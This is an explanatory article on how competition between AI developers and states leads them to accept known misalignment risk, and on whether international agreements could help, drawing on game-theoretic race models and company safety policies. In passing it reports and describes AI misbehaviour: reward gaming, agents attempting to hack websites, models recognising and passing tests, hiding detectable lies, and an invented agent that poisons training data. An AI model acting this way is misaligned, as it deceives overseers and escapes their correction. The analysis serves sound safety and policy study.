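# International agreements as a remedy for race-driven acceptance of AI risk

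## Background: two ways a dangerous AI system comes to be deployed

International agreements on artificial intelligence set common limits on how states, or companies in different states, build and use AI systems. Many of the proposals respond to competition between the organisations that build the most capable systems, and between some of the governments behind them. An organisation that doubts whether its newest system is safe may deploy it anyway, because it expects a rival to deploy one first if it waits. An agreement could remove that reason for haste. How much this would reduce the danger depends on whether people deploy a dangerous system knowingly or without realising that anything is wrong with it.

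### Misalignment, deployment and frontier developers

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend, in ways they would object to. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They have it produce many responses and strengthen the tendencies that score well on some measure of success. The measure only approximates what they want, so a system can score well without doing what they meant. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle, crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish.

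Anyone watching that boat could see the fault, but a system may also acquire an aim that matches the intended one throughout training and differs from it only later, in conditions the training didn't cover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this is hard to spot because training rewards what a system does and reveals little about why it does it, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour.

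In 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, has since described 2026 as the year leading companies first lost control of AI agents in real incidents, which were still small enough for people to contain. Some of the agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

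Deployment means putting a system to real use. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, places it at the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He adds that this point can be blurred, because a developer may increase a system's influence gradually. The familiar form of deployment is public release, but a company or government can also deploy a system internally, using it only within the organisation that built it.

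Deploying an AI system internally is in some respects riskier than releasing it to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including models that comply with any request. Companies may also let these versions do things that customers' versions cannot, such as change experimental code or start training other systems. Apollo Research predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies developing them. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the AI company Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues.

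Laws have been slow to cover the internal use of AI systems. When Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules in January 2026, they found that California and New York explicitly covered internal use but left key terms undefined. A proposed US federal law provided for enforcement only after external release. The European Union's AI Act appeared to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those built solely for scientific research. Drafters of an international agreement face the same choice about when obligations begin. If they begin at public release, a developer can comply in full while already using its most powerful system internally.

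A frontier developer is a company or state programme building the most capable AI systems of the day. Anthropic and OpenAI are examples. There are few frontier developers at any moment, though the group changes over time.

### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

In a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems with objectives of their own would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His estimate was roughly 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later. In particular, he had to explain why a developer would deploy a system that was going to seek power against the developer's wishes. If engineers could not build aeroplanes that reliably stayed in the air, people would probably not fly, rather than keep dying in crashes. Safety failures are also expensive for the firms responsible. The 737 MAX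 crashes cost Boeing an estimated 20 billion dollars directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

Part of his answer is that developers will mostly weed out the systems that plainly misbehave, since these are of little use to anyone. The systems to worry about are useful ones that behave well in testing. Whether a developer deploys such a system then depends on what the decision-makers believe about its alignment and how they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of deploying it, both if it is aligned and if it is not.

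Developers may wrongly believe a system is safe because they tested it too little, used weak tools, or ran tests that didn't resemble real use closely enough. Carlsmith adds a reason specific to AI. A system that has long-term aims and understands its situation has an incentive to behave well during testing, because deployment will give it more influence to pursue those aims. Passing every test, including tests for deception, would then be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

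A developer with accurate beliefs about the risk can still expect to gain more than it loses by deploying a dangerous system. The possible gains include profit, prestige, national power and cures for diseases. Some of these would come soon whether or not the system is aligned, and the developer may expect to contain any trouble that follows. Most of the possible harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions, where the emitter keeps the benefit and the rest of the world shares the damage.

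He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A severe enough AI catastrophe would also hit the people who caused it, possibly at once, which should make them more careful than the owner of a coal plant. But he replies that any single deployment may add only a little to the total risk, so each decision looks tolerable while the risks accumulate across many developers. He also notes that people have often risked their lives for power, glory or a cause, so some decision-makers might accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, chance of dying.

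Competition makes this worse. Safety work takes time away from capability work, so a developer that would have tested for longer if its position were secure may cut testing short to keep up. Its rivals then have reason to cut theirs, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Carlsmith does not treat this spiral as inevitable. Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first to market, yet the industry has not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces maintain a minimum standard. His report leaves open the empirical question of whether AI will have such a standard.

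### The undetected route and the accepted-risk route

Two invented cases show how differently the same outcome can come about.

In the undetected route, people deploy a dangerous system because they have not found its misalignment. For example, a company might spend two months testing a new research agent, which passes every test because it recognises them as tests. The company then has the agent prepare the data for its next model, and the agent alters the data so that the next model will share its aims. Nobody on the safety team knowingly accepted this risk, and any of them would have stopped the project if they had known.

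In the second case, the accepted-risk route, people deploy a dangerous system although they know of the risk, because they judge it worth taking. For example, testers in a government programme might tell its head that a new system has about a one in ten chance of escaping its operators' control, and ask for another year. If her intelligence service also tells her that a rival state will have a comparable system in four months, she may believe both reports and still approve the system. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about such reasoning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

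The first case is plausible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by November 2026, standard evaluations had failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Human review offers limited backup. At Anthropic, staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of AI activity that automated monitors flag each week.

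Many real decisions will fall between the two cases. Suppose testers catch a system lying, retrain it, and see no more lies, so the manager concludes that the problem is fixed. Carlsmith warns that penalising the lies may have taught the system to avoid only those that testers can detect. In that case, the manager had evidence of misalignment but discounted it. Carlsmith also expects some developers to press on even after clear warnings, because they think the risk is lower than others do or are willing to accept more of it. He again uses climate change as an example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus in the 1980s, but emissions continued.

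People discount evidence for different reasons. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction, and they fear that early success with alignment could breed complacency. People may also be honestly uncertain. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. Rivalry can also bias judgment, since a manager who would lose ground to a rival by delaying has a motive to believe the reassuring interpretation of a test result. Outsiders may be unable to tell which of these reasons led a manager to discount the evidence, and the manager may not know either.

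### Why the route matters for the choice of remedy

The two invented cases differ in what would stop the deployment. The company in the first case would cancel if it learned the truth about its agent. The programme head in the second already knows the truth, but she would change her mind if she had good reason to believe that the rival state would also wait.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they need the self-control to stand still while the lamp works. The lamp represents progress in making AI safe, the flashlight represents the ability to evaluate risk, and standing still represents restraint in developing more capable systems. The undetected route corresponds to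 a failure of the flashlight, and the accepted-risk route corresponds to explorers who see the slime but walk into it anyway because another group is close behind.

An agreement that makes waiting safe directly addresses the second failure, in which a developer knowingly accepts the risk because of a race. It doesn't improve the tests for misalignment, although it may leave more time to use them. Even a perfect test would not have stopped the programme head, whose testers had already told her about the risk. But a race that shortens testing also makes undetected misalignment more likely, so easing the race could help somewhat with both failures.

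Even when a developer knowingly accepts the risk of deploying a dangerous system, rivalry is only one of the pressures. A developer with no competitors would still keep the profits while most of the danger fell on everyone else. Reassurance about rivals would not change its decision, because it has none. Preventing the deployment would take a rule that forbids it or a penalty that makes the developer bear more of the risk.

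### What counts as an international agreement

Four kinds of arrangement count as international agreements here, and they overlap. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one model, and some treaty systems rely on an inspection body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. A political declaration records what governments jointly believe or intend, but has no legal force. For example, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which followed the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, recognised particular risks at the frontier of AI but did not cap anyone's development. A bilateral arrangement involves two governments, most obviously the United States and China, and can be a full treaty or an informal understanding. Companies in different countries can also make commitments to one another or to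 a group of governments.

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, each describing how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. A plan gives rivals little assurance if the company wrote it alone and can rewrite it when a competitor pulls ahead. Such a plan becomes part of an agreement when others commit to something comparable in return.

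Restraint by a single party falls outside the definition, though it may do some good. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who by then worked at Anthropic, describes a developer that "burns" its lead by using it for safety work. This requires no sacrifice from rivals, but it lasts only as long as the lead does. He is comparatively hopeful about national regulation, which can restrain all the companies within one country but not competitors abroad. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) similarly conclude that governance below the level of the state reduces some risks but is insufficient when individual incentives work strongly against it. Coercion is harder to classify. A state that slows down because another threatens to sabotage its data centres has not agreed to anything, but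 most real bargains mix inducements with threats, and Carlsmith accepts that the meaning of "voluntary" becomes unclear in such cases.

### The four outcomes of a two-party race

If two states each have a frontier developer and each choose whether to advance to a more powerful system now or hold back until it is safer, their choices can combine in four ways.

If both states hold back, they give up some benefits for a while but gain time for safety research, and neither pulls ahead through haste. If both advance, each faces the risk from its own system and from the other's, and neither can count on winning. If only one advances, it may secure a lasting advantage, provided its system stays under control. The state that waits gives up that chance and is still exposed to the danger, because a system that escapes control would not affect only the country that built it. For a cautious government,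 waiting while the other state advances is the outcome to fear, since it gains neither safety nor influence.

Carlsmith gives an illustrative example of a government that expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If it believes the rival will rush, it has a strong case for rushing too, because the risk is lower and the surviving world would be more to its liking. If it believes the rival will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a favourable place in the surviving world may well not be worth that.

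Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance even though both would have preferred mutual restraint. The government in this example is instead in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but must be confident that the other will. An agreement is more promising in a stag hunt because neither side has to be held to a promise it would rather break. But the situation is fragile, since a player who expects the other to advance will advance too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

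Both games assume that the players see the danger. A government that thinks misalignment is a fantasy has no reason to sign an agreement to hold back, because it will rank the outcomes differently. It would most like to advance unopposed, and Carlsmith observes that it might not even prefer mutual restraint to a race in which everyone rushes.

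## How competition makes a known risk worth taking

The programme head in the earlier example approved a system with a one in ten chance of escaping control because she expected a rival to deploy soon. A short calculation shows how much risk a rival can lead a careful person to accept.

### The acceptance threshold

Each outcome has a score for how much the programme head values it. The best outcome, in which her programme deploys first and keeps control of its system, scores 1. A catastrophe scores 0, whoever causes it. If the rival deploys first and keeps control, the outcome scores 1 − W, where W is how much she minds losing. W ranges from 0, if she does not care who wins, to 1, if she considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

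Suppose she believes that deploying now carries a risk p of catastrophe. She then expects the best outcome with probability 1 − p, so deploying is worth 1 − p to her.

If she waits, there is a probability q that the rival deploys first. The rival's system carries its own risk, r, so this possibility is worth (1 − r)(1 − W) to her. There is also a probability 1 − q that the rival holds back. Her programme then deploys later, after more safety work, at a lower risk s, which is worth 1 − s. Altogether, waiting is worth:

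q(1 − r)(1 − W) + (1 − q)(1 − s)

She does better by deploying now whenever 1 − p is larger than this sum. In other words, she deploys when p is below her acceptance threshold, p*:

p* = 1 − [q(1 − r)(1 − W) + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that W is 0.5, r is 0.2 and s is 0.05. If she is certain that the rival will go first, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and her threshold is 0.60. She would rather deploy a system with a 59 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe than wait. If she is certain that the rival will hold back, waiting is worth 0.95 and her threshold falls to 0.05, so she would refuse the one-in-ten system. The threshold rises steadily with q, and she would approve that system once she put the chance of the rival going first above about 9 per cent. Only her expectation about the rival changes across these cases, while her values and her evidence about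 the system stay the same.

An agreement can lower three of these quantities. Mutual restraint lowers q, the chance that the rival goes first. A release standard that the rival also follows lowers r, the risk from the rival's system. A promise to share the benefits lowers W, because losing is then less bad for her. Both r and W matter only to the extent that she expects the rival to go first.

A careless rival (a high r) makes her more willing to take risks herself, because waiting does not protect her from the rival's system. If the rival is certain to go first, the formula simplifies to r + W(1 − r). She will accept as much risk as the rival would impose on her anyway, plus an extra amount to avoid losing.

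*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar choice about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. In its example, American officials believe that a system they are about to build has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. They also believe that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if they do not, and that Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. Not building then carries twice the chance of disaster, so officials who care only about national survival will build.

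The formula simplifies by assuming that a developer who deploys now is sure to be first, and that a developer loses nothing by waiting if its rival also waits. Real developers forgo profits while they wait, so many would accept a risk above 0.05 even without a rival. The formula also measures a catastrophe only by how bad the decision-maker considers it, regardless of how many other people would suffer.

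### How rivals push each other's safety down

So far we have treated the rival's plans as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation about the programme head, so each side's safety cuts prompt further cuts by the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out where these cuts stop, and many later models of AI competition build on it.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between zero and an upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team values its own safe win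 at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the teams' enmity, which plays the same role as W.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will try to win if it has any chance of doing so without causing a disaster. To discourage it, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3. The follower could then win only by giving up safety altogether, which guarantees a disaster. So the leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

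If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6. The follower would have to lower its own safety level below 0.3 to overtake the leader. It does better by letting the leader win, which gives it a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even that. With enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

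| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here. More surprisingly, more knowledge of where the teams stand usually does too. A team that has no idea where it stands has little reason to cut safety, because a small cut is unlikely to decide the race and could spoil a victory it would have won anyway. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to make that cut, because it may determine who wins. But when enmity is low and capability has little effect on who wins, teams that know everything about one another can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

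In this model the highest score always wins, which seems unrealistic because the weaker team in research sometimes gets lucky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. In the paper, a race is decisive if a small lead almost guarantees victory. When a lead of 0.1 gives a state only a 52 per cent chance of winning, cutting safety gains it little, so both sides stay careful. More decisive races are generally more dangerous.

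Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge makes states less safe than knowing only their own capabilities if a lead of 0.1 raises the chance of victory to about 65 per cent or more. In less decisive races, it makes them safer.

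Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect when the public launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were in a close race, and they revived a delayed satellite project. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations and did not test the model against a wider set of races.

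The kind of information that parties to an agreement exchange matters. Learning that a rival is keeping its promise to wait lowers q, but learning that the rival is only a month behind could raise it. The teams in these models can choose only how carefully to race, so the danger from information in the models applies to parties with no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the outcome their model predicts, and that building trust, sharing technology or merging would reduce enmity.

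### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives conditions under which even a large danger does not stop a race by itself. In the paper, two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. The first to deploy takes the whole prize. If the system is misaligned, both sides suffer the same loss.

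Suppose the prize is worth 4, deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe. A side that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −1.8, so a side with no rival would not deploy. But if the other side deploys first, the side that waited gets no prize and still faces the 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it can expect −4. Because −1.8 is better than −4, both sides rush to deploy first.

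Doubling the harm from a catastrophe to 40 makes going first worth −5.8 and coming second worth −8. The gap is still 2.2, because the possible catastrophe lowers both values equally. Tan calls the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it covers prizes between 1.25 and 6.25 when the harm is 20, and its upper limit rises to 11.25 when the harm is 40. Greater harm therefore does not slow the race, but it widens the range of prizes for which racing is a mistake.

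Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to refrain. In Tan's race, the side that refrains suffers the catastrophe anyway. The result is worse if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because a larger potential catastrophe then gives each side more reason to deploy sooner and keep its rival from going first.

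Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety will race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's result assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy a system that is just as dangerous (q = 1 and p = r). The acceptance threshold is then r + W(1 − r), which is above r however small W becomes, so the side deciding whether to wait always deploys. If the rival might also wait, waiting may avoid the catastrophe altogether, and a large enough catastrophe does become a reason to wait.

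Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But his result holds fixed what each side expects the other to do, and a credible pause would change that. He allows for such a change when he discusses monitoring, where a leader who could confirm that its rival was far from deployment would go back to weighing the risks properly. He expects this to last only until someone comes close to deploying, since a follower who learned that its rival was close might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

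### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Tan starts with a race already under way. Whether rivals could have avoided it depends on whether they began in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would advance even if the other held back, or in a stag hunt, which many writers on AI call a trust dilemma.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. One of them will reach AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, its chance improves, but any acceleration makes the resulting system more dangerous for both countries.

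Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, and that coming first is worth 6 units more than coming second. A country then gains 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 units, by accelerating alone. If the harm that both countries suffer when either accelerates is less than 1.5, each accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is more than 1.5, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, and they are in a trust dilemma. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, since it will suffer the harm either way.

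Some people think the prize is too large for restraint to last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be extremely unstable, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, since a country cannot retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. He thinks the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" for deterrence to work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other.

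The essay responds with a model in which the present situation continues if neither side builds superintelligence. A country whose rival is holding back must then choose between that situation and a gamble on victory or doom. If doom is as bad as victory is good, the gamble stops being attractive when the risk of doom passes 50 per cent, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because a country can't lose to a rival that is holding back.

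This last step shows that restraint means different things in the essay and the RAND model. In the essay, it means that nobody builds the system. The RAND model assumes that somebody always builds it, so restraint leaves each country with an even chance of coming second, and each is still tempted to improve its odds.

The programme head's threshold was 0.05 when the rival held back, assuming that her own programme would be the one to deploy later. If each side instead has an even chance of being first after the wait, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and her threshold rises to 0.29. If both sides' systems carry a risk between 0.05 and 0.29, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain by waiting together but each would rather deploy while the other waits. Above 0.29, they face a trust dilemma, because each would rather wait if the other does. On this reasoning, rivals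 would find it easier to keep an agreement not to build a system at all than an agreement to move slowly towards a prize that one of them will still win.

Katzke and Futerman also arrive at the trust dilemma, but by a different argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival that sees such a weapon coming has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it might have enough power to end democracy at home. A government that wants to survive should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same.

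In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government facing these payoffs would hold back if it saw more than a one in nine chance that its rival would do the same. This low threshold depends heavily on how little a side gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the government would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so.

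Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for conditions in which a state would pause even while its rival raced. In their model, a state that wins after pausing has no risk of losing control of its system, but one that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of doing so, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Whether a state would pause then depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

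Two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest may be fairly confident that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, they are then in a race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to succeed.

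The last of these situations would be the most hopeful, since each state would pause for its own sake, but it depends on a loose definition of a pause. At the higher level of confidence, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and doing so safely, which is why pausing unilaterally can reduce the danger in the model. Under a strict moratorium, the pausing state would have no such chance and its pause would not protect it from the rival's system, so the case for pausing would again depend on the rival pausing too.

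Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognise how harmful losing control of AI would be, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. They do not claim that governments already rate this harm highly enough, which they treat as a separate question in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven.

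### Whether reassurance is enough

If rivals are in a trust dilemma, an agreement mainly has to convince each of them that the other is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could do this. They also doubt that states would need to threaten one another with punishment, because a breach would restart a race that nobody wants. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

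In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, so an agreement has to penalize breaches or reward compliance. If the shared cost in the RAND example is 1, accelerating alone still brings a net gain of 0.5, so the expected penalty has to be larger than 0.5. If a cheat has an even chance of escaping detection, the penalty itself has to be larger than 1.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also find a middle range of risk in which developers need outside pressure. They simulated developers who copy whichever strategy is succeeding. In a short race where unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, safe development is better for the group once the chance of disaster passes 33 per cent, but developers do not adopt it by themselves until the chance reaches 78 per cent. The researchers conclude that regulation could do harm when the chance is below 33 per cent.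 They count only the developers' own gains and losses, so their conclusion is a poor guide to technologies whose failures would mostly hurt other people.

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint without a formal penalty, because each can threaten to stop holding back if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues find that this works best when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Each side must also be able to detect cheating. The threat weakens as AGI gets close, because its arrival ends the repeated dealings. A state that thinks it is one step away has little to fear from a rival who threatens to speed up in response.

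The two governments may also have different incentives because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose that one puts it at 40 per cent and the other at 15 per cent, and that each expects an even chance of being first after the wait, as in the adjusted example above. The first would keep an agreement as long as it trusted the second, but the second would be tempted to break it however much it trusted the first. An agreement that offered only reassurance would therefore restrain only the more cautious government.

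Unequal capabilities can divide rivals in a similar way. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leader prefers to pause, while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. But in the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

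The game can also change during an agreement. If safety research during a pause brings the risk down from 40 to 15 per cent, two governments that only needed reassurance at the start will both be tempted to go first. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect pausing to serve a state's interest only until it would gain more from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. An agreement that began on trust alone might therefore need penalties most towards its end, when the systems look nearly safe enough to deploy.

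## Evidence that rivalry is the reason developers and states accept risk

Models of AI races show that a rival could lead a careful person to accept a large risk, but not that this happens in practice. Rivalry is the reason a developer accepted a risk only if the developer would have waited had its rival waited too, and nobody can observe that directly. The best available indirect evidence comes from the rules companies have written for themselves, employees' accounts, government statements, and a few cases in which a developer slowed down while its competitors did not.

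### Competitor clauses in company safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety rules that let their precautions depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model in that area without comparable safeguards. A model is "High" if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. The safeguards are for models that could contribute to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To lower them, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model, and must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the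 overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

This clause is narrower than the programme head's reasoning. OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has released a model, and the justification is that once the world is exposed to a rival's poorly guarded model, OpenAI's own safeguards protect people less than they did before. This justification therefore rests on the danger of the rival's system (r in the formula for the acceptance threshold), not on how much OpenAI minds coming second (W). The clause still ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the conduct of a less careful company. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further, but its September announcement *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

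Anthropic has moved further from unconditional promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if its safety measures were not ready before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, it attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

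The policy replaces the old pledge with conditional ones for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But if even one competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

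Anthropic has stated in advance that it would wait if its competitors were far behind or careful. These conditions resemble the ones that lower the acceptance threshold. If competitors are far behind, none is about to deploy (q is close to zero), and if they are careful, their systems are relatively safe (r is low). Of all the evidence about companies, this statement comes closest to showing that rivalry is the reason they accept risk.

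There are two reasons to treat this evidence with caution. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the policy describes a risk the company expects to accept rather than one it has taken. The company also has an interest in giving rivalry as the reason. A promise to pause is easy to keep while dangerous models are far off, and much harder once a company has both powerful models and many customers. A company that wanted to escape such a promise for commercial reasons would probably blame its competitors too.

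Anthropic's policy requires scrutiny when the company uses competition to justify accepting risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's precautions with those of its competitors and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. But Anthropic can amend the policy with its board's approval.

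### What employees say

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace AI development. One signatory, Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, added that he had seen the speed of progress pressure companies to cut corners on safety.

The employees' letter is good evidence that many insiders think developers are accepting too much risk, but only weak evidence that rivalry is the reason. The employees appealed to the government, which fits the view that their companies are trapped in a race. If any company could safely slow down alone, its staff could have asked their own managers. But employees who thought their managers cared mainly about money would also have reason to ask for outside control.

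A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This account makes rivalry part of the explanation but doesn't separate it from profit. He also said that more senior employees are more concerned. If so, companies are unlikely to be continuing only because they are ignorant of the danger.

Other employees have a lower opinion of their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training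 new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

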